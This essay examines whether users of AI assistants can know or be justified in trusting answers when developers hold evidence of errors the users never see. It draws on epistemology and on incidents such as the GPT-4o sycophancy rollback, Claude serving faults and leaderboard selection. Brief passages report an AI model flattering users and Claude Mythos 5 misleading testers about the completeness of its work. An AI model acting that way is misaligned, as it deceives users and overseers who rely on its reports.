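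Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs the model on test questions, checks it for safety, has experienced staff talk to it, and gives it to a small number of users for comparison with the existing version. This time the test questions and the user trial both gave good results, but some of the staff testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its release process had no test for it. It weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision.

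OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes combined badly, though each looked beneficial alone. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The same preference would have biased the user trial. If people like being agreed with, a trial that measures how much they like the model cannot show that it has become too agreeable. Anyone who judged ChatGPT by how satisfied they were with its answers had the same problem, and users had little else to go on. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and it concedes that its release notes included too little information.

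By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, and to publish known limitations even with minor updates. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress rather than to block launches.

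The testers' unease was weak evidence. If OpenAI had disclosed that some staff thought the model felt slightly off, users still would not have known which answers to doubt or why. OpenAI also knew before the launch that the new version had been trained partly on users' ratings, and that nobody had tested whether it had become too agreeable. Disclosing that would have been more useful.

### Three faults in Claude

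In August and early September 2025 many people complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic explained why in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which describes overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the figure was 16%.
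- From 25 August, misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters could turn up in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code.
- Also on 25 August, Anthropic released new code for choosing the next token. This exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, and as a result the system sometimes dropped the most probable token.

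About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages from the same person were then likely to go there too, so one user could get many poor answers in a row while another noticed nothing.

Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The symptoms also varied between types of hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Staff knew complaints were increasing, but they did not immediately connect a sharp rise on 29 August with a routine change made that day. Some users suspected Anthropic of saving money by lowering quality at busy times.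 Anthropic denied this, saying it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

In this case, users had part of the evidence, the bad answers, and Anthropic had the server records that could explain them, but it took weeks to connect the two. Until then, a user who got one odd answer could reasonably attribute it to chance. Reading other people's complaints would have given her a better reason for doubt, but she still couldn't have known whether her own messages were going to the wrong servers. Anthropic fixed the faults during September and promised more sensitive tests, including continuous tests of the live system.

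### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Many people choose between models using public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena uses the votes to score each model. The score measures what voters prefer, which is related to accuracy but not the same, as the GPT-4o episode suggests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers had privately tested many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4. Visitors to the leaderboard could not tell how many other scores had gone unpublished.

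The number of variants matters because scores contain random error. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants differ in quality, some of the winner's lead will be real, and choosing it is sensible product development. But a reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much of it is luck. New votes on the chosen model would gradually remove the error, as long as the old votes didn't count towards its score.

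Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to the site's data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights received about 30% combined. In an experiment, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark that imitates the leaderboard. That result is weaker evidence about the leaderboard itself, where people do the judging.

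LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said that in March 2024 it had published its policy on testing unreleased models, that every developer could submit models, and that some chose to submit more than others. It also said that listing scores for models the public could not use made no sense. This reply addresses the charge of secrecy better than the statistical objection. LMArena could have published the number of variants behind each score without listing the variants themselves.

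Llama 4's ranking had already shown how misleading a published score could be. The version that Meta entered on LMArena's leaderboard ranked second when it appeared in April 2025. It was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta's announcement did say that it was experimental. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd. LMArena changed its policy and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

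### Redactions in Anthropic's Risk Report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its most capable models. It redacted some details and included a section on the scope of the redactions. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk from behaviour contrary to what people intend) from "very low" to "low", the Japanese news site ITmedia reported. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, Claude Mythos 5 had sometimes misled testers or users about the quality and completeness of its work. Anthropic also disclosed lapses of its own, and the contents list of thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* includes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

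METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on misalignment using the internal version of the report. The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

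Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the right overall conclusion but thought too highly of the monitoring. The monitoring is meant to catch harmful behaviour by AI agents, so the review provides little evidence about whether Claude answers ordinary questions correctly. The review is unusual, though, because an outsider saw both versions of a developer's report and said publicly how they differed. Readers learned from it that some of the missing examples were unfavourable, but not what they were.

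Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from the internal report.

Anthropic redacted much more from a later METR study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had cut confidential details because they might speed up other developers' work. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions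 made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would give away commercial secrets and help others go faster, which would make the risks worse. METR was free to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### Concealment, selection, redaction and delay

The cases differ in why the evidence did not reach users and in who could have obtained it:

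| Case | Why users lacked the evidence | Who had it or could have obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Failure to pass warnings on, then deliberate concealment | Fujitsu and the Post Office; claimants, through the courts |
| Epic sepsis model | Selective publication, and too little outside testing | Epic, in part; any hospital that tested the model |
| GPT-4o update | Failure to pass a warning on | OpenAI |
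| Faults in Claude | Slow detection | Anthropic, from its server records; users, in part |
| Chatbot Arena | Selective publication | LMArena and the developers |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Redaction for stated reasons | Anthropic and METR |

Some of these labels are debatable. "Deliberate concealment" fits the Post Office's conduct after Clarke's advice in 2013, and the notes from 2010 suggest that it began earlier, but the label does not fit an engineer who logged a fault so that colleagues could deal with it. Epic is only partly a case of selective publication, because it shared accuracy figures with its customers and may never have had results as poor as Michigan's. At OpenAI, the warning did reach the people who decided on the launch, but it went no further than them.

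The labels describe the conduct of whoever held the evidence. They matter a good deal for assigning blame, but less for working out what a user had reason to believe at the time. A subpostmaster whose shortfall came from a bug Fujitsu had logged saw the same screen as one whose shortfall came from a bug nobody had yet found.

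## Does evidence the user has never seen take away her knowledge or her justification?

Neither subpostmaster could tell whether Fujitsu had logged the bug, so it is hard to see how the log could have changed what either was justified in believing. But some well-known thought experiments suggest that evidence a person has never seen can stop her from knowing something, even when her belief is true and justified.

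### Harman's three cases

The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1973), in *Thought, Selections*, describes three people with true beliefs, each of whom is unaware of some misleading evidence.

- An assassin kills a political leader. The leader's associates fear a coup, so they announce on national television that the bullet killed a secret service man instead. Before the announcement, a reporter who saw the killing had phoned the true story through to his newspaper. Jill buys the paper and believes the story. Everyone else has heard the denial, and those who have also read the paper may not know what to believe.
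- Donald told you he was spending the summer in Italy, and you saw him off at the airport. He is in Italy, but he wants you to think he is in California, so he writes letters saying so and has someone in San Francisco post them to you. Two of them are in the unopened pile in front of you when someone asks where Donald is. You say Italy.
- A library detective sees Tom, whom he knows well, steal a book. He testifies to this at a university hearing and goes back to work. Later that day Tom's mother testifies that Tom was thousands of miles away and has an identical twin. She is lying, but nobody at the hearing knows that.

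Harman concludes that none of these people knows. He finds it implausible that Jill would know about the assassination simply because she lacks evidence that everyone else has. He admits that the cases are hard to judge, and asks readers to compare each one with a version in which the contrary evidence doesn't exist. If they are more willing to say that Jill knows when there was no broadcast, the broadcast must matter somehow.

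Harman still thinks Jill's belief is justified. He treats all three as Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who argued that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In a standard example, Mary's friend Nogot shows her the ownership certificate for his Ford, and she infers that one of her friends owns a Ford. Nogot's car has just been repossessed, but another friend, Havit, happens to own one. Mary's belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge. On Harman's account, reasoning that depends on a false conclusion, here that Nogot owns a Ford, cannot give anyone knowledge.

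Jill seems to have reached no false conclusion about the leader, the reporter or the newspaper. Harman therefore proposes that whenever we infer something, we also infer, usually without saying so, that there is no undermining evidence we haven't seen. Jill's unspoken conclusion is false, so she lacks knowledge. But it was reasonable for her to draw it, so her belief is still justified.

### Why some unknown facts must be harmless

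Television's denial of the killing is a factual defeater for Jill's belief, since learning of it would remove her justification. Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, suggest that adding such a fact to a person's evidence would presumably make her belief significantly less probable. Adding the flag on the tax user's answer to her evidence would have the same effect.

Harman rejects the simple theory that a person knows something only if there are no factual defeaters for her belief, because small changes to his cases seem to restore knowledge while leaving a defeater in place. He thinks that the detective knows if everyone at the hearing knows that Tom's mother is a pathological liar, that you know if Donald never posts his letters, and that Jill knows if a saboteur cuts the television wire and only the conspirators in the studio hear the announcement. Yet Jill would still lose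 her justification if she learned only that someone had announced the leader's survival.

He also gives a general argument, which the tax case can illustrate. Let *h* be the claim that the assistant's answer is right, which the user is 90% confident of. Let *k* be the claim that a particular ticket will win a lottery with ten million tickets, and suppose that it will. The claim "either *k* or not *h*" is then true, because *k* is. If she learned that it was true, and nothing else, the probability of *h* would become

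P(h | k or not h) = (0.9 × 10⁻⁷) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷

or less than one in a million. Almost all of the ways in which the claim could be true involve the answer being wrong. The same trick works against nearly any belief that is less than certain. If every factual defeater destroyed knowledge, very little would survive.

A theory of this kind therefore has to separate the defeaters that destroy knowledge from those that don't. Harman says he cannot state the difference. He calls the destructive kind "undermining evidence one does not possess", but this label provides no test for new cases.

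Harman argues that getting new evidence can change what a person knows. He uses this point to answer a puzzle that he credits to Saul Kripke. If a user knows that an answer is right, she knows that any evidence against it is misleading, so it seems she could ignore a flag even if she saw it. On Harman's view, once she sees the flag, she may no longer know that the answer is right, and then she no longer knows that the flag is misleading.

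### Goldberg's dilemma

In *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Goldberg (2024) argues that Harman's middle position, on which unseen evidence removes knowledge but leaves justification intact, is not viable. If Goldberg is right, either the broadcast has no bearing on whether Jill knows, or it takes away her knowledge by defeating her justification. Anyone who takes the first view must explain why so many readers feel strongly that Jill doesn't know, and anyone who takes the second must accept normative defeat, which Goldberg describes as a minority view.

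The middle position looks unstable when we compare Jill with Mary. Mary's evidence about Nogot's car has nothing to do with the fact that makes her belief true, that Havit owns one. Jill's evidence is connected to the truth in the way she thinks, since the reporter saw the killing and the paper printed what he dictated. The only thing against her is that she has not considered some relevant evidence, and that is normally a criticism of someone's justification. Harman defends his extra inference by pointing out that good scientists try to make sure they have overlooked nothing. That is a sensible standard for inquiry, but it too seems to concern whether a conclusion is justified.

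In *On Social Defeat*, Madison prefers to say that Jill knows, relying on a distinction between two kinds of luck. A belief is evidentially lucky if the person was lucky to get her evidence, and veritically lucky if it could easily have been false given how she formed it. Only veritic luck rules out knowledge. Jill was lucky to pick up the newspaper rather than turn on the television, but given what she read, it was no accident that she was right. Readers may mistake her nearly lacking knowledge for actually lacking it.

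Madison offers another explanation for readers who still think that Jill doesn't know. If her method was to rely on trustworthy news sources in general, it could easily have led her to the broadcast and so to a false belief. Her belief would then be veritically lucky, which would explain why she lacks knowledge without appealing to a special kind of social defeat. This explanation depends on the broad description of her method, which Madison says Goldberg suggested. Madison favours a narrower one, "believing this newspaper report".

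Baker-Hytch and Benton go further and deny that knowledge requires the absence of defeaters. Suppose you get the right answer from a working calculator, and Devious Dave then tells you, falsely, that its wiring makes it wrong half the time. They hold that even if you believe him, you may still know the answer, since his lie changed neither the calculator nor how you got the answer. Many philosophers would disagree. Baker-Hytch and Benton use the rule that we should believe only what we know to explain what is wrong with keeping the belief. Anyone who accepts this rule should give up a belief once she comes to think it isn't knowledge.

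If even Dave's lie can leave knowledge intact, a broadcast Jill never heard should not take away hers. But their rule does not explain why readers deny that she knows, because she has no doubts to ignore. Madison's suggestion about near misses better answers that part of Goldberg's challenge.

Their defence of knowledge also applies only when the evidence is misleading. If Dave had been right about the wiring, they would say you never knew the answer, because your method was unreliable from the start.

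### A secret flag and a public denial

Of the 150 flagged tax answers, 70 are right. For each of these, the flag is misleading evidence about the answer, because it casts doubt on something true. But it is not misleading about the assistant, which gets most flagged questions wrong. Jill's case is different because the newspaper story she relied on is as trustworthy as it looks.

The botched test described earlier, which wrongly puts a good assistant's accuracy at 50%, is a closer match for Jill's case. If nobody outside the company has seen the result, the case resembles the one in which the saboteur cuts the wire, and on Harman's view the user can still know things from the assistant. If the 50% figure had been widely reported and she had missed it, she would be in Jill's position. Harman's view therefore implies that secrecy can protect a user's knowledge, at least when the secret evidence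 is misleading.

In Harman's cases, though, evidence can matter without being public. Donald's letters are private, but they matter because they have reached your table. Tom's mother speaks only to the people at a hearing, but they are the ones deciding whether Tom stole the book. A flag in a log that nobody reads is like a letter still in Donald's house. A flag that the user could display by changing a setting is more like a letter in her unopened post. If engineers at the company read the flag and doubt the answer, the case partly resembles the hearing, except that the engineers are not deciding anything about her taxes. Harman has no general test, so his account can offer only comparisons like these.

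Goldberg's two options make it even harder for a secret flag to matter. If unseen evidence has no bearing on knowledge, neither does the flag. If unseen evidence works through normative defeat, the flag matters only if the user should have had that evidence, which is harder to argue for a closed server log than for a widely televised news story.

But the user may lack knowledge because of the errors that the flag indicates. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* gives a version of a well-known case in which a man called Henry points to a barn by the road and calls it a barn. He is right, but local people have secretly replaced nearly every other barn in the county with papier-mâché fakes. Intuitions divide over whether he knows that it is a barn. Each of the 70 right answers is like a real barn among 80 fakes, and whether Henry knows does not depend on whether anyone has kept a list of the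 fakes.

### Pritchard's argument from safety

Many philosophers who deny that Henry knows would say that his belief is not safe. A belief is safe if, given how the person formed it, it could not easily have been false. A belief can be probable without being safe. If you believe that your lottery ticket has lost just because the odds against it were huge, you are almost certainly right. But you don't know it, because you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. You can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the correct numbers.

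In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) uses this distinction to argue that trusting generative AI does not give users knowledge, even though its answers are generally reliable. He compares it to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. Nobody should trust such a parachute. He argues that a source of information deserves trust, and can provide knowledge, only if it could not easily be wrong, and that generative AI does not meet this requirement.

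Pritchard's evidence is that these systems sometimes invent facts and even sources, and usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user challenges it. He takes this to show that they display what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", rather than confusion or an intent to deceive. On this view, training makes accurate answers the default, but the system is not concerned with whether they are true. Pritchard also cites image systems that describe one picture correctly and fail badly on another that people can't tell apart from it.

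Pritchard allows that a user can still gain knowledge with the help of AI if she checks its output, and that later systems might be safe enough to trust. But if his argument is right, the tax user doesn't know any of the 900 right answers, flagged or not, when she believes them simply because the assistant gave them. Her experience of its accuracy shows only that it is reliable, which on this argument isn't enough for knowledge.

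### Whether falling error rates make a difference

Models have become much more accurate on some tests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* scores them from −100 to 100 on factual questions, penalising false answers and rewarding models that abstain when unsure. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. In the first results (Artificial Analysis 2025), the top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Gemini 4 Carbon has since scored 54.

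Pritchard could accept all of this, because the parachute in his example is also very reliable. A better test of safety is whether small changes that shouldn't matter turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on web research and customer service tasks. They ran each task five times and tried five rewordings of it. They measured consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Models often failed to repeat their successes. Over two years, accuracy improved a lot, but overall reliability, which included consistency, improved only slightly.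 But these tasks take many steps, so a run has more chances to go wrong than an answer to a single question.

A model's individual answers can also be unstable when its total score is steady. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), researchers gave 19 models the same test six times, changing only the four practice images that came first. On average, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once. For some models the changes largely cancelled out, so the score hardly moved.

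Other results favour newer models. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked models to choose between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens in a game and an even chance of winning 20. They report that the best models of 2026 tend to give more stable answers than older ones when the researchers repeat or reword the question. They say this is because newer models more often calculate which option pays more on average. An assistant might be similarly steady on tax questions that require applying a familiar rule to some figures, but much less steady on questions about an obscure exemption.

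Models' readiness to retract false statements is weaker evidence than Pritchard suggests, because they also retract true ones. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged seven frontier models with counterarguments and found that even similarly accurate models differed substantially in how often they abandoned correct answers. A retraction therefore doesn't show that the original answer was careless. The variation is also a reason not to treat generative AI as a single source that is either safe or unsafe.

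Pritchard's conclusion is probably too broad. If an assistant gives the same right answer to a question no matter how often people ask it or how they word it, that answer could not easily have been wrong. But he could reply that the user's method is to believe whatever the assistant tells her about tax. That method covers the unstable answers as well as the stable ones, and she can't tell them apart.

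Showing her the flags would help with this. Pritchard observes that skydivers carry a reserve parachute so that one failure will not easily kill them. A user who believed only unflagged answers would be similarly protected. Her lower error rate wouldn't guarantee safety, but her new method would exclude the questions the assistant most often gets wrong. Hiding the flags may therefore prevent her from knowing some of the 830 right answers that carry no flag.

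### Justified and right without knowing

Suppose the user believes one of the 70 right answers that carry a flag. For an evidentialist, the assistant's good record is enough to justify her belief. But the assistant gets most questions of this kind wrong, and if she had asked a slightly different one, she could easily have formed a false belief in the same way. If knowledge requires safety, her belief is justified and true but isn't knowledge.

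A reliabilist might deny that she is justified, depending on how broadly one describes her method. Baker-Hytch and Benton's rule implies that she should not have held the belief, since it wasn't knowledge. They would excuse her, though, because she had no reason to suspect that it wasn't knowledge.

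## If the system is unreliable, was the trust ever justified?

Reliabilists can say that a user's trust in an unreliable assistant was never justified, so hidden evidence of its unreliability has no justification to defeat.

Suppose another user, Ruth, has an assistant that gets only 40% of tax questions right. By luck, nearly all the answers she has checked were correct, so her experience has been just like that of the user whose assistant is right 90% of the time. The developer has a test report with the 40% figure but has not shown it to anyone. According to simple reliabilism, Ruth's beliefs about tax were never justified, because her way of forming them produces more false beliefs than true ones. On this view, they would be unjustified even if the report did not exist, and reading it would not take away any justification because she never had any.

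An evidentialist disagrees, because the two users have the same evidence and so either both are justified or neither is. A long run of confirmed answers is good evidence, so Ruth is justified in trusting the system until she reads the report.

### The deceived thinker

The best-known argument for the evidentialist's verdict comes from Stewart Cohen, quoted at length in Littlejohn's *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*. Cohen supposes that an evil demon has made our perception, memory and reasoning unreliable without our noticing. Our experience would be just as it is now, and we would have the same reasons for our beliefs. Cohen thought it clear that those beliefs could still be justified. If he is right, justification does not require reliability. Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem, to distinguish it from Descartes's use of a demon to raise doubts about knowledge.

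Users of AI can end up in a similar position without a demon. The people whose Claude requests went to the wrong servers in 2025 had no direct way to tell. If a worse fault had made the assistant wrong more often than right, a simple reliabilist would have to say that users lost their justification when the fault began, even though they had noticed nothing and were doing nothing differently.

Littlejohn replies that the deceived thinker has an excuse, which is different from a justification. In a scheme that goes back to J. L. Austin, someone is justified if they had sufficient reason for what they did, and excused if they didn't but don't deserve blame. Beddor illustrates the difference with a driver whose speedometer has just broken and shows 59 miles an hour when the car is doing 61 in a 60 zone. The driver is speeding but is not to blame. Littlejohn thinks we would feel the same sympathy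 for someone with a good excuse as we do for the deceived thinker, so our sympathy can't show that her beliefs are justified.

Beddor is not fully convinced, because the deceived thinker seems to believe as she should. It would be odd for her to reject what she sees or to suspend judgement about it. The same is true of Ruth, who would look stubborn if she refused to believe an assistant that had been right almost every time she checked. Beddor also sees little independent evidence that people confuse being justified with being blameless.

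Some reliabilists try to count the deceived thinker as justified by changing where they measure reliability. One proposal measures it in the world of whoever is judging whether the thinker is justified. Perception is reliable in our world, so we can truly say that the demon's victim is justified. This doesn't make Ruth justified, because she lives in our world, where her assistant is unreliable. Another proposal measures reliability in normal conditions, meaning those in which the process can fulfil its function. That could justify a user whose question went to a faulty server, because the assistant would have been reliable on a working one. It wouldn't justify Ruth, because her assistant is working as well as it ever does.

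### Computational reliabilism

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed computational reliabilism, a version of reliabilism for computers. It responds to the problem that nobody can check every step of a large simulation or neural network. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, quote its central claim: a person's belief about the results of a simulation is justified if it results from a reliable computational process. She does not need to follow the steps, but Durán and Formanek expect her to have grounds for thinking the process reliable. They list four: tests that verify and validate the system, analysis of how robust its results are, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Of these, the tax user has only part of the system's history.

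Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, extends the account to algorithms generally and sorts these grounds, or "reliability indicators", into three types. They concern the system's technical performance, how well it puts scientific concepts and theories into practice, and whether it stands up to debate and testing in the wider community. Things go wrong when an indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing:

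- Good results from a face recognition system are an inadequate indicator once people start wearing surgical masks.
- One neural network sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. Durán considers that figure the wrong indicator, because the network used no theory of what leads people to crime.
- NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman whose pets' medicines were listed under her name. Nobody had an indicator that covered this possibility.

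The tax assistant's 90% record is inadequate in this sense. It is a fair guide to the assistant's accuracy on tax questions overall, but it overstates that accuracy on the questions the assistant tends to get wrong.

Schmidt and Blatt, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, object that computational reliabilism concentrates too much on the machine, when a belief comes from the machine and the person together. When a rescue robot's screen reads "door, 100%", a novice may treat this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable beliefs in another. Durán now accepts that the process is broader than the algorithm, but Schmidt and Blatt complain that he doesn't work out the consequences.

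They also argue that the required level of reliability rises with the stakes. An assistant that is right 90% of the time might be reliable enough to tell someone which receipts to keep, but not whether to claim a deduction that could bring a large penalty. Many philosophers reject this, holding that the stakes affect what we should do but not whether a belief is justified.

Their remaining objection is that most users cannot assess a system's reliability. Users need certifiers, institutions with the expertise to test systems and enough public scrutiny to deserve trust. Developers would have to give certifiers a "construction model" that lists the main design choices, the problems they foresee and what they have done about them. This is sensible, but developers could still hide evidence from the certifier. If a developer withholds the error flags, users will rely on a certificate that is weaker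 evidence of reliability than they think.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives another reason to want more than a good record. Training can produce many models that do equally well on test data but behave very differently in use. Unusual cases may also be more common in the world than in the test data. Duede therefore denies that scientists can justify belief in a model's reliability by its test results alone. The tax user's record partly avoids this problem because it comes from real use. But a few months of her questions may include hardly any about obscure exemptions, so she could still underestimate how often the assistant fails on them.

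### Strange errors

Two equally accurate sources can fail in very different ways. The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagines Roger, who is nearly always right about which pictures show cubes but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Such a mistake hardly changes Roger's accuracy, but Humphreys thinks it should shake our confidence in everything else Roger says about cubes.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that machines are prone to strange errors. They define a strange error as one that results from a change in the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and that would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the truth. In one case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a neural network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Unaltered photographs can also cause strange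 errors.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right and a medical AI that gets 990 right. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If only the number of errors mattered, the AI's judgement would be better justified, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the kind of error matters too. We can usually ignore what a human expert's errors are like because we make similar ones ourselves, but we can't assume that a machine's errors resemble ours.

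Their argument supports a conclusion about risk better than one about justification. The oncologist makes 50 errors for every 10 that the AI makes, so if the AI's errors do more than five times as much harm on average, relying on it will do more harm overall. That could be a good reason not to act on the AI's advice, but its answer would still be more likely to be true than the oncologist's. To conclude that the AI's answer is less justified, we would need a further premise, such as Schmidt and Blatt's claim about stakes.

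Strange errors are also harder to guard against. The client of an accountant who is right 90% of the time can guess that most mistakes will concern complicated rules, and get a second opinion on those. If an equally accurate AI assistant makes mistakes on tasks that look easy, its users won't know what to check, so an error flag would be especially useful to them. However, Rathkopf and Heinrichs's examples come from older image classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how often current language models make strange errors.

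Humphreys suggests calling a system reliable only if its errors never exceed some fixed limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that testing could never prove that a system meets this condition, and that the rule might exclude accurate systems in favour of worse ones whose mistakes look more familiar. When a system makes an error, Durán would first run it again under similar conditions. If the error recurs, the cause is probably systematic; otherwise it may have been bad luck, and we can keep our opinion of the system.

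### Which process counts?

A figure such as the tax assistant's 90% depends on how one describes the process, which is the source of the generality problem. *Reliable* describes a type of process, and the process behind any belief belongs to many types at once. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) discusses someone who sees a maple tree through a window. Vision in general is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by the look of its leaves is more so. But she is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case glass, and that type of process is usually unreliable.

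The tax user's way of forming her belief can be described as believing the assistant about tax (90% reliable) or as believing its flagged answers (47% reliable). Her belief is justified on the wider description, at least when little is at stake, but not on the narrower one, since most beliefs formed that way are false. Reliabilists can't settle the matter by always choosing the narrowest description. If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same question, "believing its answer to this exact question" is either 100% or 0% reliable. A belief would then be justified if and only if it was true, and most reliabilists want to allow for justified false beliefs.

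One solution is to use the descriptions that people ordinarily give. Beddor describes a study in which Martin Jönsson showed people clips from *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. In a follow-up, one group's ratings of reliability correlated strongly with another group's ratings of justification. If asked how the tax user came to believe the answer, most people would say that she asked her assistant, which favours the 90% figure.

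Other solutions focus on what caused the belief. Jack Lyons describes a process by the mental algorithms involved and the factors that affect how they run, such as lighting and attention. The flag had no effect on what the user read or how she thought about it, so his account also favours the wider description. But suppose the process also includes the model's computation. The internal states that the flag detects may have helped cause the wrong answers, which would strengthen the case for the narrower description. So the verdict depends partly on whether the process that produced her belief took place entirely in her head.

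The user cannot tell flagged answers from unflagged ones, but for a reliabilist the difference can still matter. In a world full of mirages, vision would be unreliable because people could not tell mirages from water. Still, if distinctions like this can determine whether a user's trust is justified, she may never be able to find out whether it is. Better probes will keep finding narrower groups of answers that are mostly wrong, and some of those groups will include answers that now seem safe. An evidentialist can ignore any distinction that doesn't affect the user's evidence.

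A reliabilist might get the same result by saying that a flag changes the user's belief-forming process only when she sees it, from believing the assistant about tax to believing an answer despite a warning. *Defeaters and the generality problem* (2021) treats the whole problem of defeat as a case of the generality problem. Beddor doubts that this will always work. People might still describe her as believing what her assistant told her, and a warning she completely ignores may have no causal influence on her belief.

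The wider description seems better for judging the user, because it fits what she was doing and why. The narrower one is more useful to someone deciding whether to check the answer. But if the wider description is right, the user has prima facie justification after all, and the reliabilist must explain whether the flag defeats it.

### Goldman's account of defeat

Goldman (1979) proposed that a person's belief is defeated if she has another reliable process available and would not have held the belief had she used that process as well. (The other process may also be conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually produces true beliefs from true beliefs.) Beddor's *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat* (2015) applies this to a variant of the red-light case, in which Consuela sees a red vase in good light but ignores a usually reliable informant who tells her that it is a white vase under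 a red lamp. Trusting the informant is also a reliable process, and if she had done so, she would have given up her belief that the vase is red.

Much depends on which processes are "available". Goldman excluded gathering new evidence and had in mind processes such as recalling evidence you already have and thinking through what it implies. Jonathan Kvanvig objected that if a competent person disagrees with you, you could always ask her and believe what she says, so you would lose your justification whenever such a person is within reach. But asking her is a way of gathering new evidence, which Goldman had already ruled out.

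Beddor has two counterexamples that do not depend on gathering evidence. In one, Harry sees a tree and believes that it is there. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, a thoroughgoing sceptic in 1975, would have advised him to believe then. Harry admires the Unger of 1975 so much that if he made the prediction, he would suspend judgement about the tree. On Goldman's account his belief is defeated, although he hasn't thought about scepticism for years and has no reason to doubt his eyes. Similarly, if someone using the tax assistant would stop believing it if she thought of an AI critic she greatly admired, then on Goldman's account she would lose her justification for believing even the unflagged answers, about 98% of which are right.

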